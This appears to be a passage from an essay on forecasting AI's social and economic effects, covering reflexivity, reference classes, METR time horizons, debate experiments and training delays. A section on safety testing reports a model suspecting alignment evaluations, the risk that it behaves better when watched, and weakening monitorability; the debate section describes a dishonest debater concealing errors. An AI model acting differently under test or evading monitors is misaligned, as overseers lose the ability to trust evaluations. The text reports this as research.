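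Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn economists not to just relabel the people in their models as AI agents. Developers train agents to pursue goals but cannot be sure which goals the agents have learned, and small differences from human behaviour can grow when many agents interact. They cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. A relationship between the number of sellers and the price, estimated when people set prices, might not hold when algorithms set them.

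*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports a sudden change in the choices of AI agents in a mock online shop, where they picked from eight products in each of several categories. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of its Gemini 2.5 Flash model with the official release. The products stayed the same, but the most popular toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The new model also favoured the top row of the page, whereas the old one had slightly favoured the bottom.

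The shop was much simpler than a real one, and the models are old. But two other models, which their developers had not replaced, made very similar choices in early August and late September 2025. An economy full of AI agents might therefore be quite predictable between updates and then change overnight, whereas human shoppers rarely all change their tastes on the same day.

The Lucas critique rules out forecasts that assume a statistical relationship will still hold after a change in how people or machines make decisions. An example is Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' simulation, whose links are based on past job changes. The critique doesn't show how large the error will be, and it doesn't apply to forecasts for periods in which the rules and the decision-makers stay much the same.

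### Accidents that grow

Even a forecaster with a correct theory could fail if small accidents have large effects and nobody can know beforehand which accidents will happen. People often copy one another, so the effects of an early accident can spread until they determine the outcome.

Researchers can test this only if they can run the same history several times. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reported an experiment that did so, known as Music Lab. On its website, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The researchers randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

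All eight worlds had the same songs, started with no downloads, and drew on the same pool of participants, yet they produced different hits. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th among the participants who could not see other people's choices, but first in one of the worlds and 40th in another. When the researchers made the download counts more prominent, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

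The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so a forecaster who knew the songs' quality could have ruled out some results but could not have picked the winner.

A simple model shows how copying can produce such differences. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener downloads one of them with a probability equal to its current share of downloads. After many thousands of listeners, the first song's share is as likely to be near 10% as near 50% or 90%. Its average share across many runs of the model is 50%, but knowing this average is almost no help in predicting its share in any single run.

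However, forecasts of a process like this become reliable once the early choices are over. If the first song has 70 of the first 100 downloads, there is about a 95% chance that its final share will be within nine percentage points of 70%. By then, the outcome is also much harder to change, which is another form of the Collingridge dilemma.

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, is better known as evidence of unpredictability but harder to interpret. It used a study that had followed thousands of American children, most of them born to unmarried parents, since around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams almost 13,000 variables about 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine. The teams also saw six outcomes at age 15 for some of the families and had to predict them for the rest. These included the child's school grades, whether the family had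 been evicted, and whether a parent had been laid off.

For grades and material hardship, the best predictions reduced the average squared error by only about 20% compared with guessing the average, which makes a typical error about a tenth smaller. For the other four outcomes, they reduced squared error by about 5%. The best machine-learning models were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

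The teams may have failed because they lacked data. Suppose a girl's grades fall at 14 because her best friend moves away. A survey that ended when she was nine could not have recorded this, but one conducted when she was 14 could. Or her exam results may depend on which questions she gets, which no survey could have included. We can't distinguish these explanations using the Challenge's results, because all the teams had the same data. The results do suggest that a better algorithm would not have helped much.

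Music Lab gives stronger evidence of randomness because its worlds started out the same. Even there, someone who knew every visitor's taste and order of arrival might have predicted the hits. No real forecaster will have that information, so for practical purposes the results were random. For most social outcomes, researchers can test whether missing data explains the errors by collecting more data and seeing whether the errors shrink, but they cannot run the society again.

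A group can be predictable even when its members are not. If 10,000 laid-off workers each have a 30% chance of being out of work a year later, and their chances are independent, the number still out of work will almost certainly be between 2,800 and 3,200. If people influence one another, as in a strike, the chance differences between them no longer cancel out. The argument therefore rules out confident forecasts of which worker will find a job, which company will dominate, or which protest will bring down a government, but it is much weaker against forecasts of averages.

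### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Popper's argument and the arguments about regimes and accidents apply even to forecasts that are never shared. Published forecasts have an additional problem called *reflexivity*. If people act on a forecast and their actions affect the outcome, publishing it can make it false, or make it true when it would otherwise have been false.

McDonough offers Marx's prediction of revolution as an example of a self-defeating forecast. Marx predicted that capitalism's internal conflicts would lead to revolution, but capitalists could read Marx and make concessions to prevent it. They may have done so, though nobody knows whether there would have been a revolution if Marx had never published.

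There is experimental evidence that forecasts can be self-fulfilling. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a follow-up to Music Lab in which researchers showed some of the 12,207 participants an inverted popularity ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity gradually became real. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, which suggests that there are limits to what a false belief can make true.

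Forecasts can influence what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry based its plans on it, and Gordon Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it. Sarma and colleagues do not consider this a fault, since a shared forecast can help companies and governments coordinate long-term investment. But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so many of them may make the same mistake and reinforce it.

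The same forecast can both help bring about what it predicts and help prevent it. If experts announce that AGI will arrive by 2030, investors may put in more money, which brings it closer, while legislators may pass rules that delay it. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) worry more about the first effect. Governments and companies that consider AGI inevitable will compete to build it first, and the competition could then make it inevitable. This is plausible, but it can happen only if AGI is technically possible.

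A forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if people's reaction is known and changes smoothly with the forecast, there is usually a forecast that remains correct after publication. Suppose unemployment would reach 12% without a forecast. For each percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 5%, the government creates enough jobs to lower unemployment by half a point. If *F* is the forecast, actual unemployment is

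12 − 0.5 × (*F* − 5)

If the forecaster publishes 12%, unemployment is 8.5%, and the forecast looks badly wrong. The forecast that comes true is about 9.7%.

Now suppose a forecast discourages people from training as paralegals. The number of paralegals would fall by 10% without a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point to the fall. A forecast of a 20% fall then comes true, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The forecaster would get a perfect score even though the forecast caused half the decline. The score alone doesn't show whether a forecast was useful. The unemployment forecast of 12% scored badly but prevented more unemployment than the accurate one would have.

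Both calculations require knowing how people will react, and nobody knows this for advanced AI. There can also be more than one forecast that would come true if believed, because each person's action may depend on what they expect others to do. If workers will strike only if they expect a large turnout, "nobody will strike" and "everybody will strike" might each be correct once everyone believes it. The forecaster's choice of which one to publish could then determine what happens.

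Reflexivity rules out forecasts that ignore an audience that can change the outcome. It doesn't affect forecasts that nobody acts on, and conditional forecasts can still hold when people do act. If an economist predicts 12% unemployment unless the government acts, and the government acts, a rate of 8.5% does not refute the prediction. Robust decision making, which tests a policy against many futures, avoids part of the problem because planners do not need to publish a single prediction.

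### Which past to compare with

Even if social prediction is possible, forecasters without a reliable theory usually look at how similar past events turned out. A group of such events is called a *reference class*. The *reference class problem* is that every event belongs to many classes, which can lead to different forecasts. Advanced AI resembles electricity because it is a technology with many uses, the Industrial Revolution because it could transform the whole economy, and the arrival of a new kind of worker because it can do people's jobs.

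| Comparison | What happened | What it suggests for the running question |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Large productivity gains in US factories came after two to four decades, and people found other work | Slow change, with most adults still employed in 2050 |
| Industrial Revolution | In Britain from 1780 to 1840, output per worker rose by about 46% and real wages by about 12%, according to the economic historian Robert Allen | A richer society in which wages lag for decades and workers fight for a share of power |
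| Engines that replaced horses | The number of horses and mules in the US fell from more than 20 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960 | A collapse in demand for human labour |

Better historical data would not tell us which class of historical cases to compare AI with, or which case to choose within a class. Immigrants, like AI systems, are a new group of workers, and economists mostly find that they have small effects on the average wage of people already there. But immigrants spend their wages as consumers, and their numbers grow slowly compared with software that anyone can copy. Another possible comparison is between human workers and the horses that tractors replaced, but horses could not retrain, vote or own shares in the companies that made the tractors.

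Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about whether AGI will transform society are mostly about the history and future of technological change, not about the technology itself. They divide the participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics" and find that the two groups make different assumptions about whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether technological progress is exponential.

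The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis disagree about whether technological progress is exponential. Modis supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's case that it is, but thinks progress follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. If one quantity doubles every year from 1, and another follows an S-curve from 1 towards a limit of 1,000, they reach 32 and 31 after five years, 1,024 and 506 after ten, and 32,768 and 970 after fifteen. A forecaster with only the first five years of data would need something besides that data to choose between the curves.

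Forecasters have gone wrong both by assuming that growth would keep accelerating and by assuming that it would level off. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extended the growth in coal use to human thought and expected progress to become practically infinite by 2025. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

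The same historical fact can also support opposite forecasts. Fisher and Severini cite research suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Society would then need to double its research effort over that period to keep making discoveries at the same rate. That points to a slowdown if the researchers are human. If they are AI systems whose number doubles every year, discoveries could speed up even though each takes more work.

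Fisher and Severini's claim is convincing for social consequences. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree considerably about employment in 2050 even when they assume the same level of AI progress by 2030. The claim is less convincing for what AI can do, because researchers can test that directly and AI has advanced quickly since the paper appeared in January 2025. Fisher and Severini also stress that those who expect a transformation bear the burden of proof. But someone who expects advanced AI to resemble electricity is making a claim about history too, and should have to defend it.

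One way to choose a reference class is to compare causes instead of general resemblance. Electric motors replaced muscle power but left people to do most of the thinking, so displaced workers could move to other work. For advanced AI, the task models suggest that the main cause to compare is whether displaced workers will still have other work to move to. If robots remain poor at physical work, the electricity comparison becomes more plausible for nurses and electricians, though not for paralegals. If robots become cheap and capable, the history of horses is more relevant to wages, but it is still a poor guide to political power, because people who lose their jobs can organise and vote.

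## How social simulation compares with technical research on AI

Much about a distant society is hard to predict, so a funder might prefer to spend money on technical research on measuring what AI systems can do and making them safe. The argument for putting technical research first has three premises.

1. Researchers can test the results of technical work now.
2. They cannot test simulations of a future society.
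3. How things turn out depends mainly on the technology.

If all three are true, it makes sense to study the machines first and leave most of the social questions until advanced AI exists.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizons are a good example of what technical measurement can deliver. METR measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take skilled people. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

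Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of the tasks that take a person 3 hours, 75% of those that take 9 hours, 50% of those that take 27 hours, and 25% of those that take 81 hours. Its 50% horizon is 27 hours, and on the same curve its 80% horizon is just under 7 hours. These are human working times, so the model may finish much sooner.

In March 2025, the longest 50% horizon was about one hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold a year. Nobody has nearly as clear a measure of AI's effect on bargaining power or trust in government, or one that researchers can repeat whenever a company releases a new model.

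The growth rate is more reliable than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blog post by ErnestScribbler, reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times are all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62.

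Progress can also be uneven even when the doubling time is steady. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

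Forecasters have had trouble with the measure too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra then called the software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, METR measured 27 hours, close to the original guess. That measurement used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but Cotra's March correction may have relied too much on one noisy estimate.

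### Tasks that are hard to score

METR measures time horizons on tasks with checkable answers, and AI companies can train their models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI found that recent progress had sped up mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that progress on other tasks might not have sped up as much.

METR has started to include tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are also improving at this kind of work. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline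 above the bar" on designing tests, whereas models from a year ago were clearly below it. But Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Ordinary office work often resembles these tasks more than it resembles a programming problem. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its AI capabilities index, real tasks from its staff's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

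If the internal figures are right, a model with an extrapolated horizon of 33 hours can reliably do only about one hour of real work at OpenAI. Naam's comparison combines several estimates, so the ratio could be far from 33, but even a ratio of 5 would matter to anyone who forecasts employment from benchmarks. A law firm deciding whether to replace its paralegals will care about the shorter horizon. If the horizon on real work also grew tenfold each year, it would reach 33 hours in about a year and a half, but Naam argues that it is growing more slowly and falling further behind the benchmarks.

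The case for putting technical work first is also weaker if AI improves fastest at tasks with checkable answers, because AI may then soon do much of the easily tested technical research itself. People would then contribute more by working on questions that need judgement, which include most questions about society but also many about AI safety.

### Models that suspect a test

Safety is harder to measure than skill because a system can behave well during a test and badly afterwards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of these tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test,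 testers may learn little from good results about how it would behave in an ordinary office.

AISI's staff also study how well a second AI system can catch a misbehaving one by reading its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

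Social scientists have dealt with a similar problem for decades, since people also behave differently when they know they are being watched. Psychologists may hide the purpose of an experiment or study people in their daily lives. AI researchers can likewise make tests more realistic or examine records of real use. Unlike psychologists, they can also run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point and change one sentence of its instructions.

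But outsiders cannot always check the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up AI research inside the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The first premise therefore holds for a claim such as "this model solves these tasks", but much less for "this system is safe to put in charge of a power grid".

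### Sorting claims by when we can check them

Contrary to the second premise, many social claims can be checked before 2050, and some technical claims take as long to check as the slowest social ones. The table sorts examples of both kinds of claim. The technical claims in the last three rows and the social claims in rows one, two and five are invented.

| When we can check | Technical claim | Social claim |
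|---|---|---|
| Within weeks | A model solves half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours | A lawyer's signature halves the demand for second opinions on an AI's legal advice |
| Within about two years | Horizons will keep doubling every 3.6 months until the end of 2027 | Two thirds of paralegals laid off in 2027 will have a job a year later |
| In 2030 | AI will do most office work without supervision | Few firms will let it do so |
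| In 2050 | A superintelligent system trained by today's methods will stay obedient for twenty years | Labour force participation will be 55% after rapid AI progress |
| After an accident or a crisis | A different training method would have prevented the accident | A basic income would have prevented the riots |

A survey experiment on 600 people can refute the first social claim in a few weeks. Researchers can also quickly check whether simulated people answer as real ones do, though only for today's society. Testing the claims about paralegals and firms takes longer but is still useful, because governments could act on the results before the largest effects arrive. Only the claims about 2050 fit the premise.

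Technical claims about AI in 2050, like social forecasts, rely on extrapolation from the present. No one can test a superintelligent system before it exists, so safety researchers test today's models and hope the results carry over. Sociologists do something similar when they study today's layoffs to learn about an automated economy. Both extrapolations become less reliable as AI systems or society change.

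As the last row shows, technical researchers can often settle the kinds of causal questions that remain open in social science for generations. After an accident, engineers can train another model with a different method and see whether the accident happens again. Social scientists can't rerun a country's history with a basic income. They can compare similar countries or regions, but these will differ in many other ways.

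Sarma and colleagues say that AGI forecasts also lack a track record to show how far to trust them, since so few have resolved. They add that leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years because AI gets nearly everything right. A technical test that is available now can therefore be useless by the time a legislator reads the results.

### How much depends on the technology

The third premise is plausible for a sufficiently bad technical failure, but much less convincing otherwise. If AI systems escaped human control and killed everyone, it would make no difference whether the government had chosen retraining or a basic income. But economists' disagreement about AI's pace accounts for very little of their disagreement about growth and employment. In the task models, the same machines can quadruple everyone's wages or leave half the workforce with no wages, depending on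 whether displaced workers can move to other jobs.

AI researchers' forecasts suggest a long delay between machines becoming able to do work and society using them to do it. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines to outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The wording of such questions can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, they say, but that would explain only a small part of the 69-year gap. Respondents evidently thought that factors other than machines' abilities would delay full automation.

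A rough calculation shows what the choice of priority depends on. Suppose the future is worth 0 if people lose control of AI. If they keep control, it is worth 90 if they share the benefits well and 40 if they share them badly. Suppose also that a technical programme would halve the risk of losing control, and that a social programme would raise the chance of good sharing, given control, from 50% to 60%.

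| Risk of losing control | Gain from the technical programme | Gain from the social programme |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 9.8 | 3.5 |

The technical programme is better if the risk is above about 13%. The scores and effects are invented, and a funder who thought technical research could remove just a tenth of the risk would prefer it only if the risk were much higher. But the calculation shows that someone can accept the third premise for catastrophes and still reject it as a general rule. The calculation treats the two programmes as separate, although the risk of losing control depends partly on social conditions, such as how hard companies race and whether a government can stop them.

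Social simulation and technical research are also suited to different questions. Finding out whether a particular AI system is safe requires examining that system. Role-plays about an AI treaty cannot show whether it will obey its operators, because a facilitator decides how the imaginary system behaves. Economic models cannot show this either, because the modeller assumes that machines do the work they are given.

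Technical tests also leave a gap, because who gains from an AI agent depends on facts that are not properties of the agent. An evaluator could show that an agent handles insurance claims as accurately as a trained clerk, and we still would not know whether the insurer owns the agent or rents it from a company abroad, whether the clerks find other work, or whether voters demand that a human decide every appeal.

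### People standing in for machines

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, proposed combining the fields by having social scientists help with technical safety research in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements, but people are biased and cannot judge answers they don't understand. A possible remedy is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right, in the hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

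Whether debate works depends as much on the judge as on the AI systems that argue. In 2019, AI systems could not yet argue well enough to test this, so Irving and Askell suggested using people instead. Two debaters who know a subject would try to convince a judge who doesn't, with one of them defending a wrong answer. Social scientists would design the experiments, choose and train the judges, and find out which rules help judges reach the right answer.

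OpenAI tested debate, a proposed AI safety method, in experiments with people. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but could not show the judge where the argument failed. The experiments revealed this flaw before anyone depended on the method.

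Later experiments were more encouraging. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had human debaters argue about stories that the judges could not read in full. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after hearing from a single expert who argued for a wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models. Human judges were then right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The experiments with human debaters had correctly suggested that debate could help judges who know less than the debaters.

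These tests used questions with known answers, and the debaters' main advantage was that they had read the story, so the tests don't show that a judge could follow a debate between systems far more intelligent than any person. The proposal also uses social science to improve AI rather than to study its effects on society. The results are still relevant to *AI 2040*, where voters have trustworthy AI advisers who explain what each policy would do. Researchers could test a small part of that assumption now by having two AI systems debate a tax proposal whose effects economists already know, then checking whether voters identify those effects correctly.

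### Early warning signs

Researchers from both fields can also decide together what to watch. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a three-step method for finding early warning signs, which they call canaries after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. They think surveys asking when AI will reach a given level have limited use, because a list of dates doesn't show why experts disagree or what would change their minds.

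1. Experts list milestones on the way to an event that would transform society.
2. They draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it would help to bring about.
3. Milestones that many others depend on become the canaries.

The questions should fit what each expert knows. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods they use, and a psychologist can name human abilities that machines still lack. The organisers then turn each limit into a milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against putting numbers on the arrows between milestones for very broad questions, since readers could infer more certainty than anyone has.

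Suppose most office workers lose their jobs. A group of engineers, lawyers and economists might draw the following hypothetical map.

| Milestone | Leads directly to | Who would notice first |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents do a week of office work unsupervised | Insurance cover, fewer trainees | Technical evaluators |
| Insurers cover mistakes made by AI | Acceptance by courts, fewer trainees, layoffs | Insurance brokers |
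| Courts accept AI-written documents without a human signature | Layoffs | Lawyers |
| Firms stop hiring trainees | Layoffs | Universities |

The first two milestones are the early warning signs, because everything else depends on them. Working alone, engineers would probably have chosen only the first, and economists might have waited for the layoffs, which would be too late for a warning. Insurance cover is a social fact that depends on a technical one, and someone could start tracking it now by reading the exclusions in professional liability policies.

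Cremer and Whittlestone also want the warnings to come early enough for the public to debate what should happen next, so that a few companies and agencies don't decide alone. At METR's current rate, the 50% horizon would grow from 27 hours to a 40-hour working week in about two months, which is barely enough time to convene a citizens' jury. Social milestones such as insurance cover may come later but develop more slowly, so they might give a government more useful warning.

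The arrows represent experts' beliefs, which can be wrong. AI might bring about the event without a canary occurring first, for example if large firms decide to insure themselves. Cremer and Whittlestone describe their method as a prototype. A fair trial would be to publish several maps now and check in a few years whether the milestones arrived in the order the arrows implied.

### A six-week delay

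Forecasters can also use a model of technical progress to calculate the effect of a company's decision. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Axios). The delay is at least six weeks, but other research continues. The next day, the AI Futures Project published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which estimates that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The team considers this estimate slightly too low.

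Six weeks is 42 days, so only about 6% of the delay carries through to the result. The company's researchers keep working during the delay, and much of what they learn will go into later models.

Amodei also proposed a recurring waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. In the AI Futures Project's model, this delays the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay them by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively if it stayed in place throughout.

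Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached similar results for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which a 60-day wait would delay by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are limited because companies can keep doing research with their previous model, which is only slightly worse. They point out that these delays are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's. Lifland also stresses that the medians come from wide distributions.

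Estimates like these are still useful because they compare measures that sound alike. In the model, a six-week delay is worth much less than a 14-day wait, even though six weeks is longer. Sarma and colleagues ask for forecasts that show how a decision would change the outcome, as this one does, because policymakers can do little with a bare probability. If AI would otherwise be able to do most paid cognitive work at the start of 2030, a 60-to-90-day waiting period might move that to the spring. A government would gain a few months to prepare, which is enough to extend unemployment benefits but probably not to build a new tax system.

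The estimate of two or three days leaves out how other people respond to the delay. If the delay had a 1% chance of leading to an agreement between the United States and China that postponed dangerous capabilities by two years, that chance alone would add about seven days to the average postponement, more than twice the direct effect. Lifland relies on a reaction of this kind when arguing for a much longer pause, meant partly to show China that the United States is serious. The delay could also backfire if a less careful company used the six weeks to overtake Anthropic.

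The 1% is invented, and the real figure can't be found with a benchmark or a model of AI progress. Forecasters could estimate it better by asking questions about the next few months, such as whether another leading company will announce a delay by June 2027, or whether Chinese officials will mention Anthropic's decision in talks with the United States.
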